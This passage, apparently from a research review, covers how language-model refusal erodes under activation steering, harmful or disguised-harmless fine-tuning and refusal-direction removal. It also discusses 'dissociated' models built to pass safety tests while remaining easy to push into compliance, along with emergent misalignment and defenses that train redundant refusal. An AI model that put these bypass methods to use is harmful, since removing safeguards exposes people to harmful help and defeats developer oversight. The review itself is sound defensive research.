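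Pinto found this problem in real curves. For Qwen2.5-7B steered toward refusal, the ratio ranged from 10.05 to 0.84 depending on the strength. In all five cases where Pinto could test it, the agent looked more responsive than chat at some strengths and less responsive at others. The half-effect strengths give a clearer comparison:

| Model | Steered | Half-effect strength in chat | In the agent |
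|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | toward refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | toward refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | toward refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | toward refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | away from refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | away from refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 |

Four of the six cases needed clearly less steering in the agent. Llama needed more, but that difference was no longer statistically significant under a stricter rule for excluding high strengths. In nine of the ten curves from the cases Pinto first analyzed, the half-effect strength was clearly below the strength at which coherence had half collapsed, so most of the table shows selective change.

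Steering Qwen2.5-7B away from refusal at strength 10 is well short of the half-effect point in chat but well past it in the agent. A tester who measured tolerance only in chat would therefore overestimate how much damage the agent's refusals can withstand.

The fitted maximum effects were nearly identical in the two settings, but Pinto doesn't conclude that efficacy was the same. When steering removes refusal, the effect stops growing once no refusals are left, so two curves can end at the same level even if one setting started with more refusals.

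Nobody has established why the curves shift. Activations were 9 to 14 percent smaller in the agent setting in all five cases tested, which makes steering of the same strength relatively larger. That should reduce the strength required in every case, but Llama needed more. Steering also moved Llama's activations 19 percent farther per unit of strength in the agent setting, which should also have reduced the strength required. A third explanation, that the unsteered activations start at different points along the steering direction, also wrongly predicted that Llama would need less. Pinto had registered a forecast that Gemma would need more steering in the agent setting, but it needed less.

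### Steering a model that reasons in writing

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can preserve or undo a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests. Without steering, the model refused all 100.

| Steering during the answer | Written reasoning | Compliance |
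|---|---|---|
| Yes | Kept from the unsteered run | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

The original reasoning seems to protect refusal, since steering had much less effect when the model could still read that reasoning. The researchers did not test the unsteered model with the reasoning removed, so it is uncertain how much it contributed. Removing the reasoning may itself have made some refusals fail.

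The results suggest limited functional redundancy. Steering with the original reasoning broke 39 refusals, steered reasoning without further steering broke 48, and both together broke 94. If the 39 and 48 don't overlap, 7 requests were still refused under either change alone but not under both. If they overlap completely, that number could be as high as 46. This assumes the tests used comparable steering settings, although the best layer may have differed between them.

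Scoring is also harder for this model. In a check against human labels, matching stock phrases identified only 36 percent of its refusals, while a safety classifier identified 84 percent, so Yang and colleagues used the classifier.

The experiment varied the steered layer but not the steering strength, so it did not measure a degradation curve. It does show that a reasoning model's curve would depend on whether the model rewrites its reasoning while damaged or keeps the original. In ordinary use, a damaged model writes new reasoning, which corresponds to the test with 94 percent compliance. Holding the original reasoning fixed would make the model's refusals look much more robust than they are.

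## Erosion by fine-tuning

Noise and rounding damage refusal only by chance, whereas each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the model's error on the new examples. If those examples reward compliance, every step pushes the model toward compliance. Fine-tuning can also leave the refusal mechanism intact and train other weights to override it. A model can therefore keep refusing after a lot of noise but stop after very little fine-tuning.

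Fine-tuning doses counted in training steps or examples are hard to compare across studies, because the size of a step depends on the training settings.

### Ten examples

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2-7B-chat on ten harmful examples, and both models began to answer harmful requests. Zhan and colleagues later removed the protections of GPT-4 with 340 examples. Peng and colleagues, who recount both results, ran a similar test on two open models and measured the ASR on 520 harmful requests:

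| Model | Before training | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples, the smallest number tested, caused most of the loss of refusal. These results show that refusal tolerates little fine-tuning, but not whether it declined gradually or suddenly. To find that out, researchers have to test the model repeatedly during training.

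### Onset curves

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, fine-tuned three small models on harmful examples, four per step. After every five steps, a judge model scored their answers to 60 harmful requests. Averaged over three runs, compliance first reached at least 80 percent after 10 steps in Gemma 2 2B, about 17 in Llama 3.2 3B and 25 in Qwen 2.5 3B, or 40 to 100 examples. It then stayed high for the rest of the 150 steps.

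Gemma's compliance rose from 2 percent to more than 80 percent in ten steps, with only one measurement in between, so the transition may have been sudden or may have taken most of those steps.

The order in which the models lost their safe behavior depended on the training data. With harmful examples from another source, Llama lost it first, after about 12 steps, followed by Qwen after 18 and Gemma after 20. A model's refusal rate before fine-tuning did not predict how long its safe behavior would last. Qwen already complied with 18 percent of the requests, far more than the other two, yet it lasted longest on the first dataset.

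### Models that only look safe

Jiang and colleagues also built models, which they call "dissociated," that refuse normally but are easy to push into complying. For each original model, they first trained a harmful copy and computed the direction from the original's average middle-layer activations to the copy's. They then trained another copy of the original to refuse harmful requests in ordinary use and otherwise answer much as the original did. They also trained it to comply with harmful requests when they added a small, fixed push along the harmful direction. The training also pulled this copy's middle-layer activations on harmful requests toward those of the harmful copy.

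On a scale where the original model is at 0 and the harmful copy at 1, the dissociated models' activations reached 0.98 or 0.99 at the middle layer. By the last layer they had fallen to between 0.10 and 0.41, and the models refused. Their refusals therefore depended on the later layers moving the activations back toward those of the original model.

Ordinary tests did not detect this. The dissociated models complied with at most 5 percent of direct harmful requests, no more than the originals did. A classifier run on activations also gave both kinds of model nearly the same scores. It used activations from the reply, and the replies were normal refusals. Yet shifting Gemma's activations by 6 percent of their typical size raised its compliance from 0 to 96 percent, while a random shift of the same size had no effect.

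The difference also appeared during fine-tuning. The table gives the average number of steps to 80 percent compliance. Data is "related" if it came from the same source as the examples used to build the dissociated models.

| Model | Original, related data | Dissociated, related data | Original, unrelated data | Dissociated, unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
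| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.7 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 25.0 | 5.0 | 18.3 | 5.0 |

Five steps was the earliest onset the testing schedule could detect, so some of the dissociated models may have given way even sooner.

A refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning a model can withstand. Measuring the refusal margin in ordinary use might not have helped either. The dissociated models were trained to prefer refusal by a set margin, and all three ended above it, but the size of a margin doesn't show how quickly further training will shrink it.

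Some of the behavioral tests were small, which weakens the case against such tests. On 15 jailbreak prompts, the dissociated Llama complied with five and the original with none, a difference just short of statistical significance. An automated jailbreak search, run only on Llama, succeeded on 52 percent of requests against the dissociated version and 16 percent against the original. A larger set of jailbreak prompts might have distinguished the dissociated Llama from the original.

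Jiang and colleagues tested four publicly released, safety-trained models by shifting their activations, and found a clear weakness only in Qwen2.5-7B. It complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests under a targeted shift and 8 under a random one, a far smaller gap than in the models they had built themselves. They don't claim that ordinary training produces models like those.

### Harmless data that weakens refusal

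Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data usually does much less damage. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines when it does more, and argues that the content of an example matters less than the change in behavior it requires. If a model would refuse a harmless request because the wording sounds dangerous, training it on a helpful answer pushes it from refusing to answering, just as a harmful example would. This effect may be limited to similar requests or spread to harmful ones.

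To find out when the loss of safe behavior spreads, the researchers inserted alarming words into harmless instructions, kept the original harmless answers and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. The loss spread only when the model had refused many of the altered instructions before training and had no shortcut for telling them apart from real harmful requests.

The model initially refused 94 percent of instructions that ended with four alarming words. After training, its attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests was 5 percent. When the same four words were scattered through the text, it initially refused 91 percent of the instructions, and the ASR after training was 69 percent. Words in a fixed place apparently let the model learn to ignore that place without changing the rest of its refusal behavior. The model could not ignore a single scattered word by its position either, but it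 initially refused only 33 percent of those instructions, and the ASR after training was 11 percent. Each figure comes from one training run, so only the large differences mean much.

In the margin model, the shortcut creates an exception for a recognizable group of prompts. Without the shortcut, training lowers the margin on prompts in general, including harmful ones that were not in the training data.

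Wang and colleagues then rewrote whole instructions, which left no fixed cue for the models to ignore, and varied the amount of suspicious wording in two ways. In one experiment, they made four versions of 100 examples, with the same answers but increasingly suspicious instructions. A judge model rated the trained models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

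| Instructions refused before training | Harmfulness after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

Harm rose gradually in the other experiment, which used 1,000 examples and varied the share with rewritten instructions. As that share rose from 10 to 100 percent, the attack success rate rose from 11 to 94 percent, with most of the increase occurring after the share passed 70 percent. A developer who had tested only lower shares would have underestimated the danger.

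Wang and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) by checking responses for refusal phrases, which overstates the harm here. The harmfulness score reached only 2.47, whereas training on openly harmful examples produced scores above 4.5. The models had lost most of their refusals, but their answers often gave an attacker little help.

A safety classifier flagged none of the rewritten examples or their answers as harmful, so a company that lets customers fine-tune its models can't rely on screening the data for harmful content. It could also check how often the original model refuses the customer's instructions, but this alone doesn't predict the damage. In the results with fixed words, the initial refusal rate had almost no correlation with the later attack success rate across the nine combinations of position and number of words.

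Refusal does not always decline steadily during training. In Llama-3.2-3B, alarming words at the end of the instructions caused an early rise in harmful compliance that had largely disappeared by step 300, so a single test at the end of training would have missed the worst period.

The erosion of safe behavior can also depend on how much weight training gives to each part of an example. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) taught models facts from fields such as law and medicine. In one legal dataset, citations received 81 percent of the training weight and answers received 5 percent. They report that shifting this balance steadily changed how much the safety guardrails eroded, even when accuracy on the task stayed the same.

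### Freezing layers moves the damage

If refusal depends on certain layers, a company that controls fine-tuning could keep those layers fixed. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on six models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

The researchers began by locating the damage in models already fine-tuned on up to 100 harmful examples. They ran the original and damaged models on the same text, and replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original's. If refusal returned, the later layers could still turn the original's activations into a refusal. In one set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B (layers 0 to 31), replacing layer 12 restored at most 5 percent of refusals, while replacing layer 15 restored 77 to 91 percent.

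The researchers then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. Llama's refusal rate still fell from at least 92 percent to at most 1 percent. The other five models, each frozen up to its own critical depth, also lost nearly all their refusals. In Llama, the layer at which replacement restored refusal depended on how much they had frozen:

| Frozen layers | Layer at which refusal returns |
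|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0–5 | 15 |
| 0–11 | 15–18 |
| 0–17 | 27–28 |
| 0–23 | 29–30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or later |

Freezing only the lowest layers had no effect, because training could still modify the layers it had changed before. When those layers were frozen too, the damage moved to the top of the network. Everything up to layer 17 was then identical to the original model, so training had produced compliance by changing only later layers.

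In the unrestricted run, training also changed the upper layers, but those changes were not enough to disable refusal on their own, since the model refused again when it received healthy activations at layer 15. Training only the upper layers produced different changes there, which did disable refusal.

The full series covers only Llama. The move was shorter in the other five models, where refusal returned two to nine layers above the frozen block. In OLMo-2-7B, the depth found with freezing was already within the range found without it, so that model is weak evidence of relocation. The two OLMo models also kept between 33 and 96 percent of their refusals when the researchers left only the last one or two layers trainable, so fine-tuning doesn't always remove refusal by another route when very few layers can change.

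Freezing layers 0 to 17 raised Llama's tolerance for harmful examples. Without freezing, five harmful examples cut refusal to at most 5 percent. With freezing, refusal stayed at 91 to 96 percent after five examples and held after ten, but collapsed by 25 examples. When harmful examples made up 5 percent of an otherwise ordinary dataset of 100 examples, the frozen model refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests. At 15 percent, it refused only 8 to 14 percent. Freezing could therefore protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but it offers little protection against someone who can add more.

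Counting refusal phrases also understates how much safe behavior the frozen models kept. A safety classifier rated fewer of their answers unsafe than it did for the unfrozen models, partly because many of the frozen models' answers said the request was illegal or unethical without using a standard refusal phrase.

A simple classifier could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the damaged models' activations, so the models had kept the ability to distinguish them, at least in that sense. The classifier worked nearly as well on models that had never had safety training, which suggests that the ability comes from earlier training. Harmful fine-tuning mostly breaks the link between recognizing a request as harmful and refusing it.

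### Does fine-tuning push a model out of its safety basin?

Peng and colleagues explain these losses with the safety basin, the region around a model's weights in which random changes leave refusal intact. They claim that harmful fine-tuning moves the model out of this region. They saved LLaMA2's weights after each of five passes through 100 harmful examples and plotted them along the line from the starting weights to the final ones. Each pass moved the model farther from its starting point, and it ended outside the basin.

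Almost any run that starts safe and ends unsafe would look like this, because the researchers drew the line between those two points. The plot is therefore weak evidence for the claim. The researchers also found that mixing 100 safe examples into the 100 harmful ones kept the model safe, and concluded that safety survives as long as training stays inside the basin. That conclusion is true by definition, because the basin is defined as the region where the model is safe.

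The distances measured by Chen and colleagues count against the idea, also suggested by the image of a basin, that what matters is how far the weights move. Their harmful run moved the weights far less than their run on harmless instructions did, and less still than the random noise the model withstood. If the harmful run removed refusal, as such training usually does, the edge of the basin was very close in that direction, however wide the basin was in random directions.

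Peng and colleagues nevertheless propose VISAGE, their score for the safety basin, as a way to predict the risk from fine-tuning. LLaMA2 scored higher than Vicuna and had a lower attack success rate after the same training, but the rates never differed by more than 4 points. A comparison of two models is also too small to show that VISAGE predicts this risk.

Bach and colleagues used the same picture to build a method for continual learning, in which a developer trains a model on one task after another. They reasoned that if the basin has a sharp edge, a single large update could carry the model over it, so they looked for examples with large gradients, which produce large changes to the weights. From 15,000 harmless examples, they drew three sets of 3,000, one with the largest gradients, one with gradients near the median and one chosen at random. They fine-tuned two models on each set.

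| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B: ASR | VISAGE | LLaMA-3.1-8B: ASR | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 78.5 | 3.2% | 67.7 |
| Near-median gradients | 5.8% | 65.5 | 4.9% | 59.3 |
| Random | 12.7% | 57.0 | 9.8% | 52.8 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 48.8 | 15.1% | 48.9 |

The method seems useful, but the results fit poorly with the reasoning behind it. If safety dropped abruptly at the edge, most models should end up close to their original attack success rate (ASR) or close to 100 percent. These models ended up in between, which would be expected if training gradually wore down safety margins that differ between prompts.

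Limiting the size of the updates also helped little. Over a sequence of four tasks, Qwen's average attack success rate (ASR) was 36.7 percent with ordinary training, 31.2 percent when the researchers capped the gradients, and 10.2 percent when they trained on examples with near-median gradients. The content of the examples apparently matters more than the size of the updates they cause. The high-gradient examples often required very short answers, unlike the long ones these models normally give. The averages combine stages with very different ASRs, so they could hide a sudden loss of safe behavior at one stage.

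### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also erode safe behavior other than refusal. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three versions of a model, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports. On 168 prompts from outside those fields, with eight answers per prompt, the three versions gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time, respectively.

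The same study measured something close to a margin, the likelihood of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. Fine-tuning raised this relative likelihood in all 50 fixed pairs of answers for two of the versions and in 49 for the third, although most of the answers the versions gave were still acceptable. The researchers had selected the pairs from the medical version's own output, which probably exaggerates the consistency, but the likelihood also rose in nine of ten separate pairs for each version.

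*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) summarizes two 2025 studies of when misalignment appears during fine-tuning. Turner and colleagues found that broad misalignment appeared within a narrow window of training steps. Arnold and Lörch tracked the change with order parameters, a physics term for quantities that distinguish one phase from another, as magnetization does in iron. Their order parameters were properties of the model's answers, such as alignment as scored by a judge model. They found that the size of the gradient peaked before the behavior changed.

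A threshold would produce a delay like this. The rate of weight change peaks first, and the answers flip later, once enough change has accumulated. If this peak appeared reliably, a developer could use it as a warning and stop training before the answers flip.

The gradient may not give a clear warning that fine-tuning is eroding safe behavior. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Unlike Turner and colleagues, the researchers saw no clear spike in the gradient apart from one at about step 200, which they dismiss as spurious. Even if they are right, a developer watching for a warning would have had trouble knowing to ignore that spike.

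How broadly the misbehavior spreads also depends on how much freedom the optimizer has. Many developers fine-tune a small add-on called a low-rank adapter instead of all the weights, and its rank limits how many independent directions each update can use. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained adapters to write insecure code. As the rank rose from 1 to 64, broad misalignment fell almost to zero, while the insecure code became more common. The study suggests that at low rank, it is easier for training to strengthen a general tendency to misbehave that the model already has, while at higher rank the adapter can learn the narrow task separately.

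Blocking the easiest route to damage may only delay it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalized changes to selected internal features during fine-tuning, which prevented emergent misalignment during one pass through the data. With further passes, the misalignment returned despite the penalty, much as compliance returned in Llama when the optimizer could no longer change the lower layers.

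## Training a model to hold redundant safety mechanisms

Ordinary safety training does little to make a model develop a spare refusal mechanism, because once one mechanism produces the right refusals, the training error is low and a second would barely reduce it. Several research groups have therefore damaged models while training them to refuse, so that a model can reduce the error only by developing another way to refuse. Some of their methods switch off random attention heads, and others remove the neurons or directions that carry refusal. A separate group of methods simulates an attacker's fine-tuning.

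### Switching off random heads

Huang and colleagues wanted to spread refusal over more attention heads, partly because jailbreaks seemed to work by weakening the output of a few of them. For each prompt to Llama-2, they summed how strongly the eight most important heads wrote along the refusal direction. The total was consistently lower for jailbreaks than for the original harmful requests, and one type of jailbreak bypassed one of the main heads almost completely.

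Their method applies dropout to whole heads. The training data are a model's own replies to 256 harmful instructions and to a sample of ordinary ones. When the model trains on a harmful instruction, each head in every layer has a 50 percent chance of being off, and the software doubles the output of the remaining heads to keep the total about the same size. All heads stay on for ordinary instructions. Training then minimizes:

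loss = 0.2 × error on refusals with heads missing + 0.8 × error on ordinary answers with all heads

This training produced the more gradual loss of safe behavior described earlier, so training with random losses of heads apparently helped with targeted losses too. The training almost certainly never included that exact damage, the removal of the most important heads. In any one pass, about half of 50 particular heads typically stay on, and the chance that all 50 are off is one in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

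The models also resisted jailbreaks better. Four kinds of jailbreak had succeeded on 38 to 100 percent of requests to the original models. After training, they succeeded on at most 2 percent in three of the models and on up to 21 percent in Qwen-2. The measured side effects were small. Llama-2 lost 2.5 points on a science exam, and most other scores moved by less than two points. The refusal rate for harmless but suspicious-looking requests changed by at most 2.4 points, although Llama-2 already refused 79 percent of them before training.

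Huang and colleagues compare the trained models with the originals, so some of the gain may come from the extra safety training instead of the dropout. Also, heads are missing during training only when the right reply is a refusal, so a model could learn to refuse whenever heads are missing. This shortcut would also flatten the curve, and it might be a useful fail-safe, but it would not be a second way of recognizing harmful requests. Testing the damaged models on harmless requests would show whether they had learned it.

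### Removing the parts that carry refusal

A more direct approach is to find the parts of the model that carry refusal and train it without them. *NeuronGuard* (2026) does this with neurons. One term in its loss trains the model to refuse with all neurons working, and a second trains it to refuse while its safety-critical neurons output zero. No gradient flows back into the zeroed neurons, so the second term can only change others. A third term keeps the damaged model's predictions for all possible next words close to normal, so that the model doesn't learn to produce the first word of a refusal and then break down.

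Two earlier methods remove a refusal direction from a model's activations during training. ReFAT trains the model to keep refusing without the direction. DeepRefusal removes the direction at random layers and tokens, and also trains the model on replies that have already begun to comply. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), ReFAT cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B from 53 to 10 percent, and DeepRefusal cut attack success by about 95 percent.

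The same paper describes a defense that adds decoy directions to mislead anyone trying to estimate the real one. The decoys cut the success rate of one attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 88.7 to 18 percent. This method hides the mechanism without duplicating it, so it should not protect against noise or rounding, which can damage the mechanism without anyone estimating its direction.

ReFAT and DeepRefusal each train against the loss of one direction at a time. A model could succeed at this training by developing a single backup, but it would then be vulnerable to losing both the original direction and the backup.

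### Fail-closed alignment

Coalson and Hong address this by removing more directions as training proceeds. Their method repeats three steps ten times:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction and every direction found earlier, at all layers and tokens.
3. Retrain the model to refuse harmful requests while all of them are missing.

The directions can overlap, so subtracting each one separately would remove their shared part more than once. Suppose the activation is (2, 1, 3) and the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting the activation's component along each gives (−1.2, −0.6, 3), which still contains both directions, now with a negative sign. Coalson and Hong instead compute a set of perpendicular directions, Q, that covers the same space, and remove everything in it:

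new activation = h − QQᵀh

In the example, this gives (0, 0, 3). The retraining step then minimizes:

loss = −log P(refusal | harmful request, directions removed) + λ × KL(original model, new model)

The first term is low when the damaged model gives a high probability to the refusal. The second term, computed with nothing removed, uses KL divergence to measure how far the new model's predicted probabilities on harmless requests have moved from the original model's. λ sets the weight of this second term. Without it (λ = 0), Gemma2-2B answered only 40.8 percent of harmless requests. Coalson and Hong chose λ = 1.

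They tested the trained Llama3-8B by removing the ten directions found during training, one after another. ASR rose only from 0 to 1 percent. They also trained a variant that removed only the latest direction in each round, so the model could rely on earlier ones again. As they removed the variant's ten directions, its ASR rose steadily from 0 to 97 percent.

Only removing the refusal directions together showed that the full method had produced backups and the variant had not. Counting the directions would have made the two designs look similar, because in each, five of the ten reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 80 percent when added on their own.

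The variant degrades more gradually, but it is a much weaker design, because it loses nearly all its safe behavior at an amount of damage that barely affects the model trained with the full method. The full method's curve is flat across the tested range, so the range of damage over which its safe behavior would disappear is unknown. If the redundancy model is right, the eventual collapse could be abrupt, and the measurements so far don't show how much more damage would cause it.

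### Testing the ten-direction result

The 1 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was trained to refuse with these same directions missing, so the test largely repeats damage from training. The variant was never trained with all its directions missing at once, which explains some of the difference.

The last five directions were also almost absent from the finished model. On harmful requests, their average cosine similarity with the activations was close to zero, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 for the first five. Removing directions that are barely present does little damage, so the damage from removing all ten was probably closer to that of removing five. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction captures. The shortcut in the dropout experiment is possible here too, because the directions were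 missing only on harmful requests.

A better test is to search the finished model for a new refusal direction. In an appendix, Coalson and Hong estimated one direction by averaging activations and another by optimization, and removed each separately. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests after each removal.

| Model | Original, averaged | Original, optimized | Fail-closed, averaged | Fail-closed, optimized |
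|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 66.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 92.0% | 93.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 91.0% | 93.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma2-9B | 60.0% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The protection mostly holds, so it is not limited to the directions used in training. But in Llama3-8B, removing one new direction raised the attack success rate to 17 percent, far more than removing all ten old directions from the same model did. A stricter test would keep searching the finished model for new directions and remove them together, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with an ordinary model.

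Coalson and Hong also tested a kind of damage not used in training. They used Wei and colleagues' method to find and switch off neurons important for safety but not for general ability. Three of four original models reached an ASR of at least 85 percent while losing less than 8 percent of their accuracy. The fail-closed models lost about 19 percent of their accuracy before ASR first passed 85 percent. Switching off neurons could therefore still disable refusal, but it made the fail-closed models much less useful. This is some of the best evidence that the training creates real redundancy.

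The experiments did not include quantization, ordinary pruning or fine-tuning. The neuron test resembles targeted pruning, but it provides little evidence about the rounding errors from quantization, which disturb every pathway at once.

When the researchers fixed the first 5 to 25 tokens of a reply so that it began compliantly, the fail-closed Llama3-8B went on to give harmful answers 83.5 to 87.5 percent of the time. This test changes the text rather than damaging the model internally, and the method protected three of the other models well. But in Llama3-8B, the backup pathways seem to share the weakness of acting mainly at the start of a reply and doing little once it has begun.

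### Comparing the defenses

The next table compares fail-closed alignment with four other defenses that Coalson and Hong tested. Recovery training uses replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Embedding adversarial training finds changes to the model's representation of the input text that make it comply with harmful requests, and trains it to resist them. Latent adversarial training does the same with the model's later activations. The averages for jailbreaks and harmless prompts cover five models, and those for direction removal cover four. The harmless prompts come from XSTest and resemble harmful ones.

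| Training | ASR, six jailbreaks | ASR, one new direction removed | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 28.4% | 75.4% | 92% |
| Recovery training | 11.1% | 12.1% | 59% |
| Embedding adversarial training | 4.5% | 5.5% | 46% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 22.4% | 61% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 11.8% | 60% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 2.5% | 80% |

Against jailbreaks, the method's advantage over latent adversarial training was not statistically significant (p = 0.051), but the difference was much larger when the researchers removed a direction. In Gemma2-2B, latent adversarial training lowered the average jailbreak attack success rate (ASR) from 40.9 to 3.3 percent, but removing one averaged direction still raised ASR to 56.5 percent. Resistance to jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of resistance to internal damage, even for a defense that trains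 on disturbed activations.

DeepRefusal also did less well here than the 95 percent reduction suggests. In Llama3-8B, removing an averaged direction, the kind used in its training, raised its attack success rate to only 16 percent, but removing an optimized direction raised it to 37.5 percent. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out because it has no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its published results.

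The effect of fail-closed training on over-refusal varied widely between models. After training, Llama2-7B answered 46 percent of the harmless prompts, down from 72, and Gemma2-9B answered 76 percent, down from 100. Llama3-8B's rate fell only from 98 to 92 percent, and Qwen2.5-14B's rose from 94 to 96. Each figure comes from just 50 XSTest prompts, and training included 200 others, which probably helped the models on this test.

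General accuracy fell by less than a point in all five models. Each training step took about twice the computation of ordinary fine-tuning, while the two kinds of adversarial training took about eleven times as much. Ten rounds may be more than necessary, since the jailbreak attack success rate on Gemma2-2B had fallen from 54.8 to 1.2 percent after seven.

### Varying the first word of refusals

The methods described so far damage the model during training. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, examines whether the training examples make refusal depend on a single direction, and suggests that this happens partly because the refusals begin in repetitive ways.

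The argument uses a measure called stable rank. For each harmful prompt, take the model's activations and subtract the average activations on harmless prompts, which gives one arrow per prompt. Then:

stable rank = total squared length of the arrows / largest squared length along any one direction

If 80 arrows of length 1 all point the same way, the stable rank is 80/80 = 1. If 20 point in each of four perpendicular directions, it is 80/20 = 4. A low stable rank means one direction accounts for most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so removing that direction removes most of the difference.

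A similar calculation applies to the first words of the refusals in the training data. If each different word counts as its own perpendicular direction, the stable rank is one divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common word. It is 1 if every refusal begins with "I", 2 if half do and the rest vary, and 16 if sixteen first words are equally common.

Training carries this repetition into the activations. At the last layer, a training step on the first word of a refusal pushes the activations roughly along:

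push = vector for the correct word − average vector for the words the model expected

When every refusal begins with the same word, the first part of this push is identical for every prompt. As a result, the pushes line up and training strengthens one shared direction. The actual change also depends on the rest of the network, so Labunets measured it in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights. Across 60 prompts, the changes caused by small training steps on refusals had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, close to those of the refusal activations.

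Labunets then fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words. Labunets compared the models at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60 percent of the questions. With more varied openings, the stable rank was higher and removing a refusal direction eliminated fewer refusals. Across training, removing a direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16. On 40 questions, that would be 22 lost refusals compared with 15, which is a small difference to base a recommendation on.

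The study covers one small model family and questions that nobody needs to refuse. It analyzes only the first word of each reply, and each attack removes only one direction. If varied openings spread refusal over several directions, removing several directions might work just as well. Stable rank, like a count of refusal directions, measures this spread but doesn't show whether one direction can back up another.

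Varied openings are still worth testing on larger models because they require almost no extra resources. A related method trains on longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal over more tokens. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a result in which removing a direction reduced refusals by at most 10 percent in models trained this way, compared with 70 to 80 percent in ordinary models.

### A proposed three-way trade-off

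Redundancy may conflict with other properties developers want. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, argue that safe models should have three properties: refusal that does not depend on a few components, steering toward safety that preserves the model's other abilities, and safe behavior that developers can correct with small, local changes. They found no training method that provided all three.

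The study compared three ways of teaching refusal to base models, which have had no safety training. The first is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second adds written reasoning about whether a request is safe. The third is ORPO, a form of preference training that uses pairs of better and worse replies. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 2,000 jailbreak prompts, and then the share of suspicious-looking harmless prompts that the model refused.

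| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Gemma trained with ORPO is the clearest case of the trade-off. Its most important components all had similar effects on refusal, which Nguyen and colleagues interpret as redundancy, and it resisted jailbreaks best. But it also refused 31.2 percent of the harmless prompts, and steering a single attention head did not fix this. Steering whole layers away from refusal worked better, lowering the rate to 20.4 percent.

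Gemma trained with reasoning had the opposite strengths. It rarely refused harmless prompts, and steering it toward refusal reduced jailbreak ASR by up to 18.8 points while keeping its exam scores fairly stable. But it remained much easier to jailbreak, and writing out its reasoning requires more computation for every answer. In Llama, steering toward refusal destroyed general ability. After supervised training, its exam accuracy fell from 35.5 percent to 16.5 and then to zero as steering grew stronger.

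This is limited evidence for a general trade-off. The study infers redundancy from changing components only one at a time. It also compares methods that used different training data. The ORPO models trained on a separate set of 11,179 prompts, apparently all from the safety data, and the lack of ordinary requests may explain some of their over-refusal. Fail-closed Llama3-8B still refused after losing many directions, yet it kept its general accuracy and answered 92 percent of harmless prompts, so a model can at least sometimes have redundancy and keep its abilities.

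The conflict between redundancy and local correction is hard to avoid. If refusal survives the loss of any small part of the model, a developer can't reduce over-refusal by changing a small part either. The developer can still retrain the whole model, so this drawback may be acceptable.

### Durability under fine-tuning

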